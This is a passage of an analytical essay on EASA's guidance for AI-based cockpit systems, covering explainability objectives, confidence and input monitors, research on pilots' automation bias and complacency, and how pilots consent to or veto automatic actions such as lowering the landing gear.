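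Part (d) leaves another gap because it concerns errors that pilots make with the equipment, so it does not cover a model that mistakes one object for another. EASA's guidance partly addresses this by also asking that the crew be able to detect an aircraft state that results from a system's action. But EASA acknowledges that alerts can't catch every error. A system often has no information about what the crew intended, so the crew has to spot some errors from ordinary indications such as heading and altitude. Similarly, a learned model cannot warn of a mistake that neither it nor a monitor has detected.

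Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes one such mistake from the joint work of EASA and Daedalean. A network meant to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images had included the Robinson R66 helicopter, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape.

On a Level 1A traffic display, a pilot can check a false detection like this fairly easily if the display shows where the supposed aircraft is, because the pilot can look for it. A missed aircraft is harder to catch because the display shows nothing to check. Aviation Week reported that the same project found pilots needed more insight into the system's output to help them make decisions. The project studied Level 1 applications in general, so the finding doesn't contradict EASA's view that 1A needs no additional explanations, but it does suggest that this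 view is safest where the pilot can check the output independently.

### How the need grows from Level 1B to Level 2B

In Issue 02, EASA argues that as a system gains authority, its user becomes less aware of the logic behind its decisions and actions. Explanations are meant to make up for that loss.

At Level 1A, the agency expects no change in how the pilot works. At Level 1B, the pilot must use the system's output, such as a recommended diversion, to make a decision, and needs an explanation to do so. At Level 2A, the system should also give feedback on the decisions it has taken and the actions it is carrying out. A two-way exchange becomes essential only at Level 2B, where the pilot also needs explanations to renegotiate tasks with the system.

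EASA rates the change in interaction as "medium" at both Level 1B and Level 2A, but this understates a difference in timing. At Level 1B, the pilot can normally finish reading an explanation before acting on the recommendation. At Level 2A, the aircraft may already be slowing or turning while the pilot reads, so a two-sentence explanation that is adequate at 1B can come too late.

The guidance is also less mature than its numbered objectives may make it seem. EASA calls its design principles for Level 1B an initial set. For Level 2, it combines new objectives with others adapted from existing human-factors requirements.

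### What an explanation should contain

Objective EXP-10 requires the applicant to determine how much explanation the pilot needs for each output relevant to the pilot's tasks. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous, wording that EASA takes almost exactly from CS 25.1302.

Relevance, the subject of EXP-12, is a more demanding test. An explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. "The weather at airport B is suitable" is clear, but it gives the pilot no way to judge whether B is a better choice than A. EASA suggests several things that an explanation might include:

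- the goal behind the decision;
- the assumptions and context of the system's training;
- the system's usual way of reasoning, such as the weight it gives each factor;
- the features of the situation that it took into account;
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk;
- the sources of its data.

The agency illustrates the last item with two pilots who assess the weather from different sources, whose values and reliability may differ. Both pilots need to work from the same data. An AI-based system may also take its weather data from a source that neither pilot has on screen.

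EXP-13 deals with how much detail an explanation gives, which EASA calls the level of abstraction. A long explanation may give the pilot a better understanding but takes effort to absorb, while a very short one may leave the pilot unable to follow the decision. EASA asks applicants to consider the task, the urgency of the situation, and the pilot's expertise and general trust in the system.

A pilot's trust in the system is a questionable reason to show them less detail. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while a distrustful user may want more. Pilots would probably ask for detail in the same pattern, but a pilot who trusts the system heavily is also the least likely to check it, and showing that pilot less would remove some of the remaining prompts to check.

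Under EXP-14, the pilot should be able to choose the amount of detail if the system allows customisation. EASA also describes a default set by the designer and an automatic adjustment to the situation, within limits fixed in the design. A default will suit some pilots badly, and a setting chosen in a quiet cockpit may be wrong an hour later. In a two-pilot crew, different personal settings could give the pilots different accounts of the same decision, which would conflict with the shared awareness that the guidance to CS 25.1302 requires of automated systems.

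EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. This may be the hardest of the objectives to meet. EASA lists no anticipated means of compliance for it and does not say exactly what validity means. An explanation might cite the correct runway length and wind speed even though neither had much effect on the model's ranking, in which case the pilot would be checking the wrong reasons.

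For developers, EASA mentions techniques such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. It says applicants may also use such techniques when giving explanations to pilots, and it calls the material illustrative. A saliency map over the traffic cone might have helped an engineer see that the network was responding to a triangular outline, but a pilot would have learned little more from it than where the network had found something.

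### Announcing an action and explaining it

Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when each explanation will be available, taking into account the urgency of the situation and the pilot's needs. EXP-16 adds that the pilot should be able to ask for an explanation or for more detail.

Pilots receive some of the explanation in training, before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what they learn there about how a system works and later use to interpret its behaviour. Training can shorten cockpit messages. For example, a pilot who knows that an assistant relies on routine weather reports does not need a reminder with every recommendation.

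Applicants should limit how far they rely on training to compensate for a design. In its guidance to CS 25.1302, EASA notes that authorities sometimes accepted designs known to contribute to crew error because training or procedures were expected to reduce the risk. EASA now considers that approach often inappropriate. Training is an even weaker substitute for good design when the system uses a learned model, because instructors can describe the model's general behaviour but not how it will respond to every new case.

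EASA wants the pilot to know about an action beforehand if its outcome affects the conduct of the flight. Its example is a system that can lower the undercarriage. The crew needs to know in advance because the extended undercarriage adds drag, which makes the aircraft slow down or descend more steeply unless the crew or the autopilot compensates. There is also a maximum speed for extending it. A pilot who wasn't expecting the noise and drag might mistake them for a fault, and EASA also wants actions announced early to avoid startling the pilot.

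EASA doesn't specify whether the crew must acknowledge the message. If they don't have to, the pilot can object but the system won't wait for consent, so how useful the message is depends on how much time the pilot has before the wheels start to move.

EASA expects the system to provide strategic information, meaning information with a long-term effect on the flight, while it is deciding or acting. For example, if the system slows the aircraft in cruise because of a predicted delay at the destination, the pilot can learn the reason as the speed changes. The more the information concerns short-term tactics, the earlier the pilot should receive it.

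An explanation can also follow the action. EASA gives four cases:

- the situation is too urgent for the pilot to benefit from an explanation at the time;
- the applicant has a justified reason to schedule it later;
- the pilot asks for it;
- the designers want to reinforce trust and update the pilot's understanding of the situation.

These recommendations conflict when an action is both tactical and urgent, because the pilot should be informed before a tactical action but cannot use an explanation at an urgent moment. Designers can largely avoid this conflict by separating the announcement from the explanation. "Gear down" takes a second to say and prepares the pilot for the drag, while the reason for extending the wheels early can wait until the approach is stable. EASA does not make this distinction explicitly, but the undercarriage example depends on the announcement rather than on an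 explanation of the system's reasoning.

The guidance to CS 25.1302 already expects automation displays to show what the system will do next. The announcement in Issue 02 mainly adds the reason for the action.

### One diversion recommendation in two versions

Suppose an airliner's destination closes because of snow, and a Level 1B assistant recommends diverting to airport B, 26 minutes away. Airport A is only 14 minutes away, but the latest wind report there, now 50 minutes old, shows a crosswind above the aircraft's limit. The assistant has also given some weight to B's maintenance staff and hotels.

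The crew might receive this recommendation during a calm cruise or with smoke in the cabin. The table shows how a designer might shorten the explanation for the emergency.

| Information | Calm cruise | Smoke in the cabin | What the pilot loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Airport B, 26 minutes | Airport B, 26 minutes | Nothing |
| Alternatives | Airport A, 14 minutes, and three others | Airport A, 14 minutes | A view of the remaining options |
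| Main reason | Crosswind at A, with the figure and the limit | "A: crosswind above limit" | How far the wind exceeded the limit |
| Source of the data | Routine wind report for A, 50 minutes old | Left out | The reason to ask for a newer report |
| Trade-off | Maintenance and hotels counted in B's favour | Left out | The knowledge that convenience affected the ranking |
| Confidence and training | Level of confidence, and whether training covered similar cases | Left out | A hint that the case may be unusual |

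Most of the cuts are sensible. A pilot dealing with smoke doesn't need to read about a model's training data, and EASA says a long explanation stops being effective if the pilot can't absorb it. But the age of the wind report should have stayed. In the calm version, the pilot would probably notice it and ask air traffic control for the current wind. If the wind had dropped, the aircraft could land at A and be on the ground 12 minutes sooner. Those minutes matter far more with smoke in the cabin, but the pilot then no longer sees the report's age.

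Adding "wind 50 min old" would make the emergency message four words longer. A designer could find such details by asking which facts, if wrong, would reverse the recommendation, and keep those on the display. The hotels are a different problem, because the assistant should stop considering them once there is smoke in the cabin. If it doesn't, a shorter explanation will hide the mistake.

The right to ask for more detail under EXP-16 only partly solves this. A pilot has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it, and a crew working through a smoke checklist has little time to consider what it hasn't been told.

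In older guidance, EASA warns that displays which remove clutter automatically can hide information the crew needs. If equipment drops data in an emergency to help the pilot, the applicant has to show that the required information remains. For a new way of managing displays, EASA does not consider analysis alone enough and wants applicants to simulate typical operations. An explanation that becomes shorter in an emergency seems clearly to need such a test.

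### Warnings about the system's own limits

A pilot also needs to know when the system's output has become less reliable. EASA asks the applicant to build a system that indicates its confidence in the learned component's output (EXP-04). The system must also monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence level remain within specified limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07).

The input monitor has to check both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. A visual landing system might be designed for certain ranges of visibility and sun angle. One evening, both values could be within range even though the training images included almost no cases of haze with a low sun over a wet runway. The distribution check is meant to recognise that this combination is rare, which range checks alone would miss.

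Under EXP-19, the pilot must receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation. EXP-18 requires the pilot's training and instructions to include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs. Pilots need these procedures because they can't tell from a figure such as "72% confidence" what to do during an approach. For example, a procedure might require the crew to go around if confidence falls below a set value and the pilot can't see the runway.

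Alternatively, the system can remove the doubtful output. EASA gives the example of flight director bars that disappear from the display when the data behind them is wrong. This suits a Level 1 system fairly well, since the pilot is already flying and can turn to other instruments. At Level 2A, removing the output may force the pilot to take over with very little notice.

Designers also have to choose how readily the warnings appear. A strict threshold may trigger them on so many normal flights that pilots stop paying attention, while a loose one may trigger them too late. Where alerts about basic data such as heading, altitude and fuel would too often be a nuisance, EASA prefers a readily available indication. The system could likewise display its confidence continuously and issue an alert only when the pilot has to act.

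None of these monitors catches errors that the model makes with high confidence on familiar-looking input. For example, if a traffic cone's features are similar enough to a helicopter's, the network may report a helicopter with high confidence. The absence of a warning therefore shows only that the monitors detected nothing unusual, and the pilot still needs evidence from outside the system.

### Trust compared with error detection

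EASA supports its guidance on explanations with argument and examples rather than trials in which pilots used such explanations. It describes its work on how explainability relates to trust as preliminary. It considers explanations one of many influences on trust, along with the pilot's experience, the maturity of the system and whether its decisions match expectations. It also notes that an explanation reporting a malfunction will not increase trust.

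EASA has two aims for explanations, and they can conflict. EXP-12 is meant to help the pilot judge whether a decision is appropriate and reject a bad one. Elsewhere, EASA describes explanations as a way to build trust and help users accept or follow the system's decisions. EASA takes a more balanced view in its 2026 conference paper, where it warns that people may trust a system's output too much or too little and says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

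An applicant's explanations could make pilots accept more recommendations without helping them judge which ones are correct. Suppose that, in a hypothetical trial, pilots accept 80% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, but 95% of correct ones and 55% of wrong ones with them. These results could mislead, because the pilots would make better use of good advice and probably report greater trust, but they would reject only 45% of wrong recommendations, down from 60%.

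To learn whether explanations help pilots find errors, researchers have to include wrong recommendations, preferably with plausible explanations, and compare how often pilots reject them with and without the explanation. A trial that used only correct recommendations could not show this, and neither could a questionnaire about trust. In its guidance to CS 25.1302, EASA similarly points out that if no errors occur during an evaluation, the scenarios may have been too easy.

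## Whether the pilot notices a wrong recommendation or a wrong action

EASA's levels assume that a pilot who can override a system will recognise when to do so. Researchers have tested that assumption for more than thirty years, mostly with conventional automation. In their experiments, when an automated aid failed to report a problem, people using it missed the problem far more often than people working without an aid. People using the aid also often followed its false instructions when correct information was on the same screen. In many of these cases, the human still made the decision and carried out the action, so the errors are relevant to Level 1 as well as Level 2.

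### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking automation less when it has usually been reliable. A pilot whose autopilot has levelled off correctly on several hundred flights may look at the altitude less often as the next level-off approaches. If the autopilot levels off correctly again, the missed check has no consequence and the pilot never learns that they missed it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on research for NASA, defines two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. For example, a pilot might miss a nearby glider because the traffic display didn't show it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. A pilot who turns to avoid a false target without looking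 for it has made this kind of error.

Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays a central role in both. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and reported that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it affects teams as well as individuals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" to mean the tendency to rely too much on AI systems.

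If complacency comes from how pilots divide their attention, a complacent pilot is not necessarily careless or badly trained. On most flights, a pilot with many things to monitor gains little from checking a system that is almost always right. But a pilot who seldom checks the system has few chances to catch its rare faults.

### How steady reliability and other tasks affect detection

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well the participants caught them.

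For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the second.

The constant-reliability condition included automation with constantly low reliability, so carelessness seems to depend on how steady the automation is as well as how good it is. A learned model whose parameters are frozen before certification probably resembles this condition, at least while the weather and light stay much the same. Its steady performance would give the pilot little variation to keep them alert.

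The experiment also found that participants detected failures very efficiently when watching the systems was their only task, regardless of the routine's reliability. But pilots almost always have other tasks, and one reason to give a task to a system is to free the pilot for other work. When a Level 2 system does this, the pilot no longer monitors it under the condition in which participants detected failures best.

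### Missed events and false instructions

Skitka's first experiment measured the effect of having an aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

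Of the 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as noticing the event, so the difference reflects events that students did not notice at all.

The false instructions caused more errors. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and 23% followed all of them. They could have checked each instruction just by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate.

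Even so, students with the aid performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. An airline might see a similar improvement in its routine figures and still be worse off if the few missed events were the dangerous ones.

The students followed some false instructions even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they believed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who expected more false instructions tended to follow fewer of them, while those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to follow more. The correlation with responsibility was the stronger of the two, at 0.66. A pilot could therefore doubt a system's accuracy and still leave the checking to it.

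The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, and these numbers don't predict error rates in a cockpit. The participants were students doing a button-pressing task for course credit, and a certified system should fail far less often than 12 times in 100 events. Professional pilots have more training and more to lose, but they will also see fewer failures, which may make them check less. A wrong diversion recommendation is also harder to verify than a gauge reading.

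### What airline pilots check

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in experiments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors.

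Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described trials in which pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system falsely warned of a fire, almost all the pilots shut down an engine.

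The warning system in these trials only gave information, and the pilots decided to shut down the engine and did it themselves. This division of work defines Level 1, but it did not prevent the false warning from leading to a shutdown.

The pilots' choice can be defended, though. An engine fire is dangerous and urgent, while an aircraft with several engines can normally fly on after losing one. If a pilot has to choose quickly, shutting down a healthy engine may be a better mistake than leaving a burning one running. Aviation Today also suggested that pilots may doubt themselves more than they trust the computer, since someone who has not been following events closely may assume the computer has noticed something they missed. In the trial, pilots rarely overruled this alarm, but they might scrutinize an alarm about something less dangerous more closely.

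Omission errors are harder to explain as caution, because nothing prompts the pilot to act. In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the labels showing the automation's current modes. They often did not notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

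The pilots had some reason to scan speed and altitude, which show whether the aircraft is in trouble now. A mode label shows what the automation will do next, so a pilot who misses it loses time to respond. If the autopilot has switched to a mode that will not level off at the selected altitude, the altitude reading will look normal until the aircraft has passed that level.

Under EASA's guidance, displays should show what a system is doing and will do next. The eye-tracking results suggest that such displays are not enough on their own. At Level 2A, the equivalent of a mode label might be a line of text showing that the system has chosen a new target speed. The pilot may not read that line, even if it is clear.

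### Where on the scale the costs begin

Single experiments usually compare an aid with no aid, or one kind of aid with another. Comparing many degrees of automation helps show at which EASA level pilots start to miss the automation's errors. Onnasch and colleagues did this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning later discussed it in a dispute over whether such findings apply to complex workplaces.

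The meta-analysis uses the same four functions as EASA's levels, in order from information acquisition to action implementation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of one function or extends to a later one. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. The correlation ranges from −1, where results always fall as automation increases, to +1, where they always rise.

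| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance and usually reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task themselves. As automation increased, situation awareness declined in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four, and improved in two.

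The researchers then looked at six experiments that included both automation that helps people assess a situation and automation that helps them select or carry out an action. The trade-off was much sharper in these experiments. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action.

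On EASA's scale, that is the boundary between Levels 1A and 1B, one step before the system begins to act at 2A. If the meta-analysis applies to the flight deck, Level 1B already has some of the oversight problem that EASA associates with Level 2.

The researchers' explanation supports this reading. They suggest that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better than people who have it chosen for them, and so cope better when the automation fails. If so, it matters little whether the system or the pilot then moves the controls. A pilot at Level 1B could keep some of the benefit by forming a view before looking at the recommendation, but that is difficult when the display shows "Airport B" first.

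The case for placing the boundary exactly at 1A/1B is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests:

- The researchers put decision-making and action implementation together on the far side of the boundary. Their comparison therefore cannot show how much of the cost comes from recommending an action and how much from carrying it out.
- The figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.00, because the others did not measure performance by hand after a failure.
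- The correlation measures how consistently one ranking follows another, not how large the losses were. A small but regular decline can produce a value close to −1.
- The researchers measured how well people performed a task after a complete breakdown. Spotting a single plausible but wrong recommendation is a different job, and it may be harder because nothing visibly breaks.

Evidence from a military task suggests that the step from partial to full automation matters as well. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Based on measured performance alone, the researchers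 recommended that pilots keep the final decision to release weapons.

Leaving the final action to a person therefore seems to help people stay attentive, which supports EASA's distinction between 1B and 2A. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because the drawbacks can begin when a system recommends an action and increase when it also acts. In the weapons task, however, the computer identified the target but did not recommend a course of action as a diversion assistant would, so the comparison is closer to Level 1A against Level 2A than to a clean test of the boundary between 1B and 2A.

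### The dispute over complex workplaces

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts such as pilots or air traffic controllers. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with only three such experiments they had little chance of detecting a change. Many of the tasks were also much simpler than flying an aircraft.

David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, had questioned how useful models based on levels of automation are to designers, and pointed to inconsistent results across experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning took up that concern. They considered the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but doubted that experimental data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interactions. They would rather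 study real workplaces and draw design principles from what they find.

The two researchers also tested the trade-off with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study had not been a proper test. The objection matters because such a result counts against the trade-off only if the automation fails in a way that would expose an operator's loss of awareness. Otherwise, operators may look equally capable whether they use more or less automation.

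In an earlier defence of the trade-off model, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns.

A flight deck falls between the two settings. Like control-room operators, airline pilots are trained professionals who work together and have several independent sources of information. But a pilot on final approach may have seconds to notice a fault, whereas many faults in an industrial plant develop slowly enough for operators to discuss them. The nuclear result is a reason to doubt that every step up EASA's scale makes oversight worse by a predictable amount. It doesn't justify assuming that pilots will catch a wrong action, since the trials with false warnings and the eye-tracking study both used professional pilots.

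If Jamieson and Skraaning are right about complex systems, a company could no longer argue that its product is easy to oversee because it is only Level 1A. A traffic detector at that level can lead to omission errors whenever it fails to show an aircraft, and a pilot who has come to rely on it may look out of the window less. The company would have to test the product with pilots to find out how easy it is to oversee.

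None of the experiments described so far used a learned model. A conventional aid often fails because a sensor breaks or because its designers did not plan for a situation, and pilots can learn some of these weaknesses in training. But a learned model can fail on an image that looks ordinary to a person, so experience with the system helps the pilot less in deciding when to doubt it. The older results may therefore understate how hard it is to notice an error.

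### The errors EASA expects

In Issue 02, EASA predicts that AI will lead to new kinds of human error and change familiar ones. It expects that as systems become more reliable and more common, people will rely on them too heavily without fully understanding their limits, and will be more likely to err when the systems fail. It also expects AI to use more information than the user can comprehend, to fail in unexpected ways, and to become harder to understand as it grows more sophisticated. The other sources of error it lists are biased data and unfamiliar interfaces.

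EASA then goes through the usual categories of human error. The cockpit examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Error | How EASA expects AI to affect it | Possible cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Users trust an output without evaluating it critically | The pilot accepts a diversion airport without checking its runway length |
| Omission | The user believes that the system will do a task that is actually the user's | Nobody extends the flaps |
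| Slip | Users must acknowledge and approve more outputs, so an inadvertent action matters more | The pilot presses "accept" when reaching for "reject" |
| Lapse | A user who relies heavily on AI may forget to look for relevant information | The pilot stops comparing fuel remaining with the plan |
| Mistake | Users misinterpret or misapply a solution, or rely on it too heavily | The pilot assumes that a route avoids icing when the system considered only thunderstorms |

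EASA expects commission errors to be more likely at Level 2A than at 1B, and more likely still at 2B, but gives no experimental data for this progression. The meta-analysis supports the same trend, although its sharpest change is between 1A and 1B, a step EASA's sentence leaves out. EASA's description of over-reliance applies equally to a pilot who has started to accept recommendations from a Level 1B system.

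The word "commission" also doesn't quite fit Level 2A, where the pilot may only have let a wrong action continue. A company that counted only wrong acceptances would miss these cases, so it would also need to count wrong actions that the pilot could have stopped but didn't.

EASA and Skitka use "omission" differently. In EASA's typical case, the pilot misunderstands who does what and leaves the system a task that the agreed allocation gives to the pilot. In Skitka's experiments, the students knew their tasks but still missed events that the aid had not announced. EASA's description of lapses is closer to what Skitka found, since it includes users who come to believe that the AI "has it covered". A clear list of tasks can prevent the misunderstanding that EASA describes, but it did not prevent the omissions in Skitka's experiments, where the students already had one.

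Five design objectives follow from this analysis. Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise user errors caused by the design, for example through simple interfaces and tests with a broad range of users. HF-27 covers errors in working with the AI. EASA calls this work human-AI resource management, by analogy with the crew resource management that airlines already teach. HF-28 to HF-30 require the system to tolerate user errors, make them detectable and notify the user of them.

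These last three objectives mainly help the system catch the pilot's errors. For example, if a pilot types a wrong frequency, the system should display or read back the entry before using it. The objectives don't help the pilot catch the system's errors. EASA addresses the likelihood of system errors separately, under learning assurance, its requirements for training and verifying the model.

HF-27 comes closest to addressing whether the pilot notices an error. EASA warns of incomplete or incorrect cross-checking, and says that if an AI-based system replaces one of two people, procedures must keep cross-checking at least as effective as it was with both. EASA also asks applicants to show in user trials that the system's representation of the situation matches the user's awareness of it. But the two will also match if the system is wrong and the pilot has accepted its representation, which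 is what happens in a commission error. To detect this, a trial would have to compare both with the true situation.

### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

The obvious remedies have worked poorly. In a second experiment, Skitka tested three of them: a second crew member, different kinds of training, and a prompt on the display. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and again had six chances to make omission errors and six to make commission errors.

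In the pairs, both students were responsible for monitoring. The one acting as co-pilot also did multiplication problems to simulate other cockpit duties. Having a second person reduced neither kind of error. For half the students, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, but this had no effect either.

The training came in three versions. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and a second learned that they must. The third group also learned that they must check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The table shows how many of the six false instructions each group followed.

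| Training | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students may check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students must check the aid, and learn about automation bias | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias to students cut their commission errors by about a third compared with the basic training, and it was the only measure Skitka found to work. Students who received the explanation still followed more than two in five false instructions. Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors.

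The result fits reasonably well with Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training reduced one form of the bias, following false instructions, but not the other, missing unannounced events. This is understandable, because a false instruction gives a trained person something specific to check.

The result for pairs deserves more caution because the pairs were students who had just met, while airline crews train to challenge each other. NASA also found automation bias in a simulation with two-pilot crews, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. It shows that a second professional does not remove the problem, but not whether one reduces it. This gap is important for a company that wants to rely on cross-checking by the pilot monitoring.

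Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their errors, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord made fewer. An airline can't produce that feeling simply by writing in the manual that the pilot remains responsible. Careful pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case the feeling itself may contribute little.

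The 1993 experiment suggests improving detection by changing the conditions of monitoring rather than trying to change the pilot. Participants detected failures well when they had no other task, so an operator could relieve the pilot monitoring of radio calls and data entry while a Level 2 system makes an important decision. This would be practical for a minute or two at decision height, but not for a six-hour cruise. Detection was also better when the automation's reliability varied. An instructor could introduce faults in a simulator, though no manufacturer would deliberately make a certified system less reliable.

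Letting people experience a failure during training is one of the more promising ideas. Earlier research found that it changes how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used it, so their results describe people meeting their first failure without that preparation. Pilots who have practised with a system that sometimes gives confident, plausible and wrong advice may do better, though recurrent simulator sessions would have to counteract months of flights on which the system was right.

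## How a pilot consents to, vetoes or disconnects an automatic action

Once a pilot has noticed a wrong action, the means of stopping it depend largely on when the system acts.

### Before the action or after it

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten degrees of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the first degree the human does everything, and at the tenth the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. At degrees two to four the computer only offers options. From the fifth degree upwards it also carries out the action, and each arrangement in the table gives the pilot less chance to intervene than the one before. The landing-gear examples in the table are illustrative.

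| Arrangement | Degree on the scale | How the landing gear comes down | If the pilot does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts only on approval | 5 | The system proposes "gear down" and waits | The gear stays up |
| The system acts unless the pilot vetoes the action within a set time | 6 | The system announces "gear down" and starts five seconds later | The gear comes down |
| The system acts and then reports | 7 | The gear starts to move, and a message follows | The gear comes down |
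| The system acts and need not report | 8 to 10 | The gear moves without a message, although at degree 8 the pilot can ask for one | The gear comes down, and the pilot may learn of it from the noise |

An EASA level does not specify which of these arrangements a system uses. A Level 2A system could announce each action and allow time for a veto, or it could act first and report afterwards. The pilot has full authority in both cases, but only the first allows a veto in the strict sense of an override before the action is carried out. Once the action has begun, the pilot can only stop or reverse it. This is enough if the system changes a radio frequency, which the pilot can change back in a second, but the pilot cannot recover fuel that the system has already jettisoned.

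### Consent and exception

Human-factors researchers call it management by consent when the automation needs the pilot's explicit approval to act, and management by exception when it acts unless the pilot objects. The two differ mainly when the pilot is too busy to respond, because a system that needs consent does nothing, while one managed by exception goes ahead.

Neither requiring the pilot's consent nor acting by exception, where the system proceeds unless the pilot vetoes it, is always safer. If a system needs consent to lower the landing gear and the pilot misses the request, the aircraft may arrive over the runway with its wheels up. A system that acts by exception will lower the gear at the wrong moment if it misjudges the situation and the pilot is too distracted to veto it.

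In 2000, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey of airline pilots' views on these strategies. The pilots generally preferred consent, but were more willing to accept exception when workload or time pressure was high, or when the task mattered less. That is understandable, since approving every step takes effort, but it means pilots would let the automation act without their approval just when they have the least attention available to notice a bad action and object to it.

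Pilots can consent to an automatic action without noticing that it conflicts with their intentions. In a simulator experiment published in 2001, Olson and Sarter had airline pilots evaluate proposed descent clearances, some of which would have led the automation to do something the pilots did not intend. The pilots often missed these conflicts, and time pressure made them harder to detect, so requiring the pilots' approval was not a reliable check on the proposals.

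Asking for consent more often would probably make this worse, because each request leaves the pilot less time for the others. A designer could instead reserve consent for actions that are hard to reverse, and show the pilot what the proposed action would do as well as the command. If the message reads "Descend now, cross the next waypoint 1,500 feet high" instead of just "Descend now", a hurried pilot can see a reason to object.

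A veto window has to be long enough for the pilot to hear the announcement, understand it, decide and press a button. If a system allows five seconds and the pilot spends the first four answering air traffic control, only one second remains to do all of this. The system could pause the countdown during radio calls, but only for actions that can wait.

### What objective HF-04 asks for

Objective HF-04 in EASA's Issue 02 applies when the system takes a decision that requires validation under the crew's procedures. The applicant should then enable the system to request a cross-check from the pilot. EASA models this on the existing "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain decisions or actions. The rule reduces errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing.

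The veto appears in the means of compliance that accompany the objective, not in the objective itself. There, EASA says that Level 2A systems must give relevant and timely feedback so that the user can "double check or veto any decision/action taken". The applicant should allow the user enough time to intervene, given how much there is to read and how critical the action is. The system should also present the request through a suitable channel, such as a visual message when the pilot is already listening to something else.

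HF-04 covers both management by consent, where the system asks the pilot to validate an action, and management by exception, where the pilot has an opportunity to veto it. EASA leaves the choice between them to the procedures, so the people who write the crew's manual will largely decide which actions need a pilot's approval.

It is less clear whether a Level 2A applicant has to meet HF-04. EASA introduces this group of objectives as applicable to Level 2B, but then names Level 2A in the text on vetoes. Applying HF-04 to Level 2A is the better reading, because EASA gives the pilot full authority at that level, and the pilot can do little with that authority unless feedback arrives in time to act on it. A company could still cite the introduction to argue that a simpler system is exempt.

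### The disconnect button and the control column

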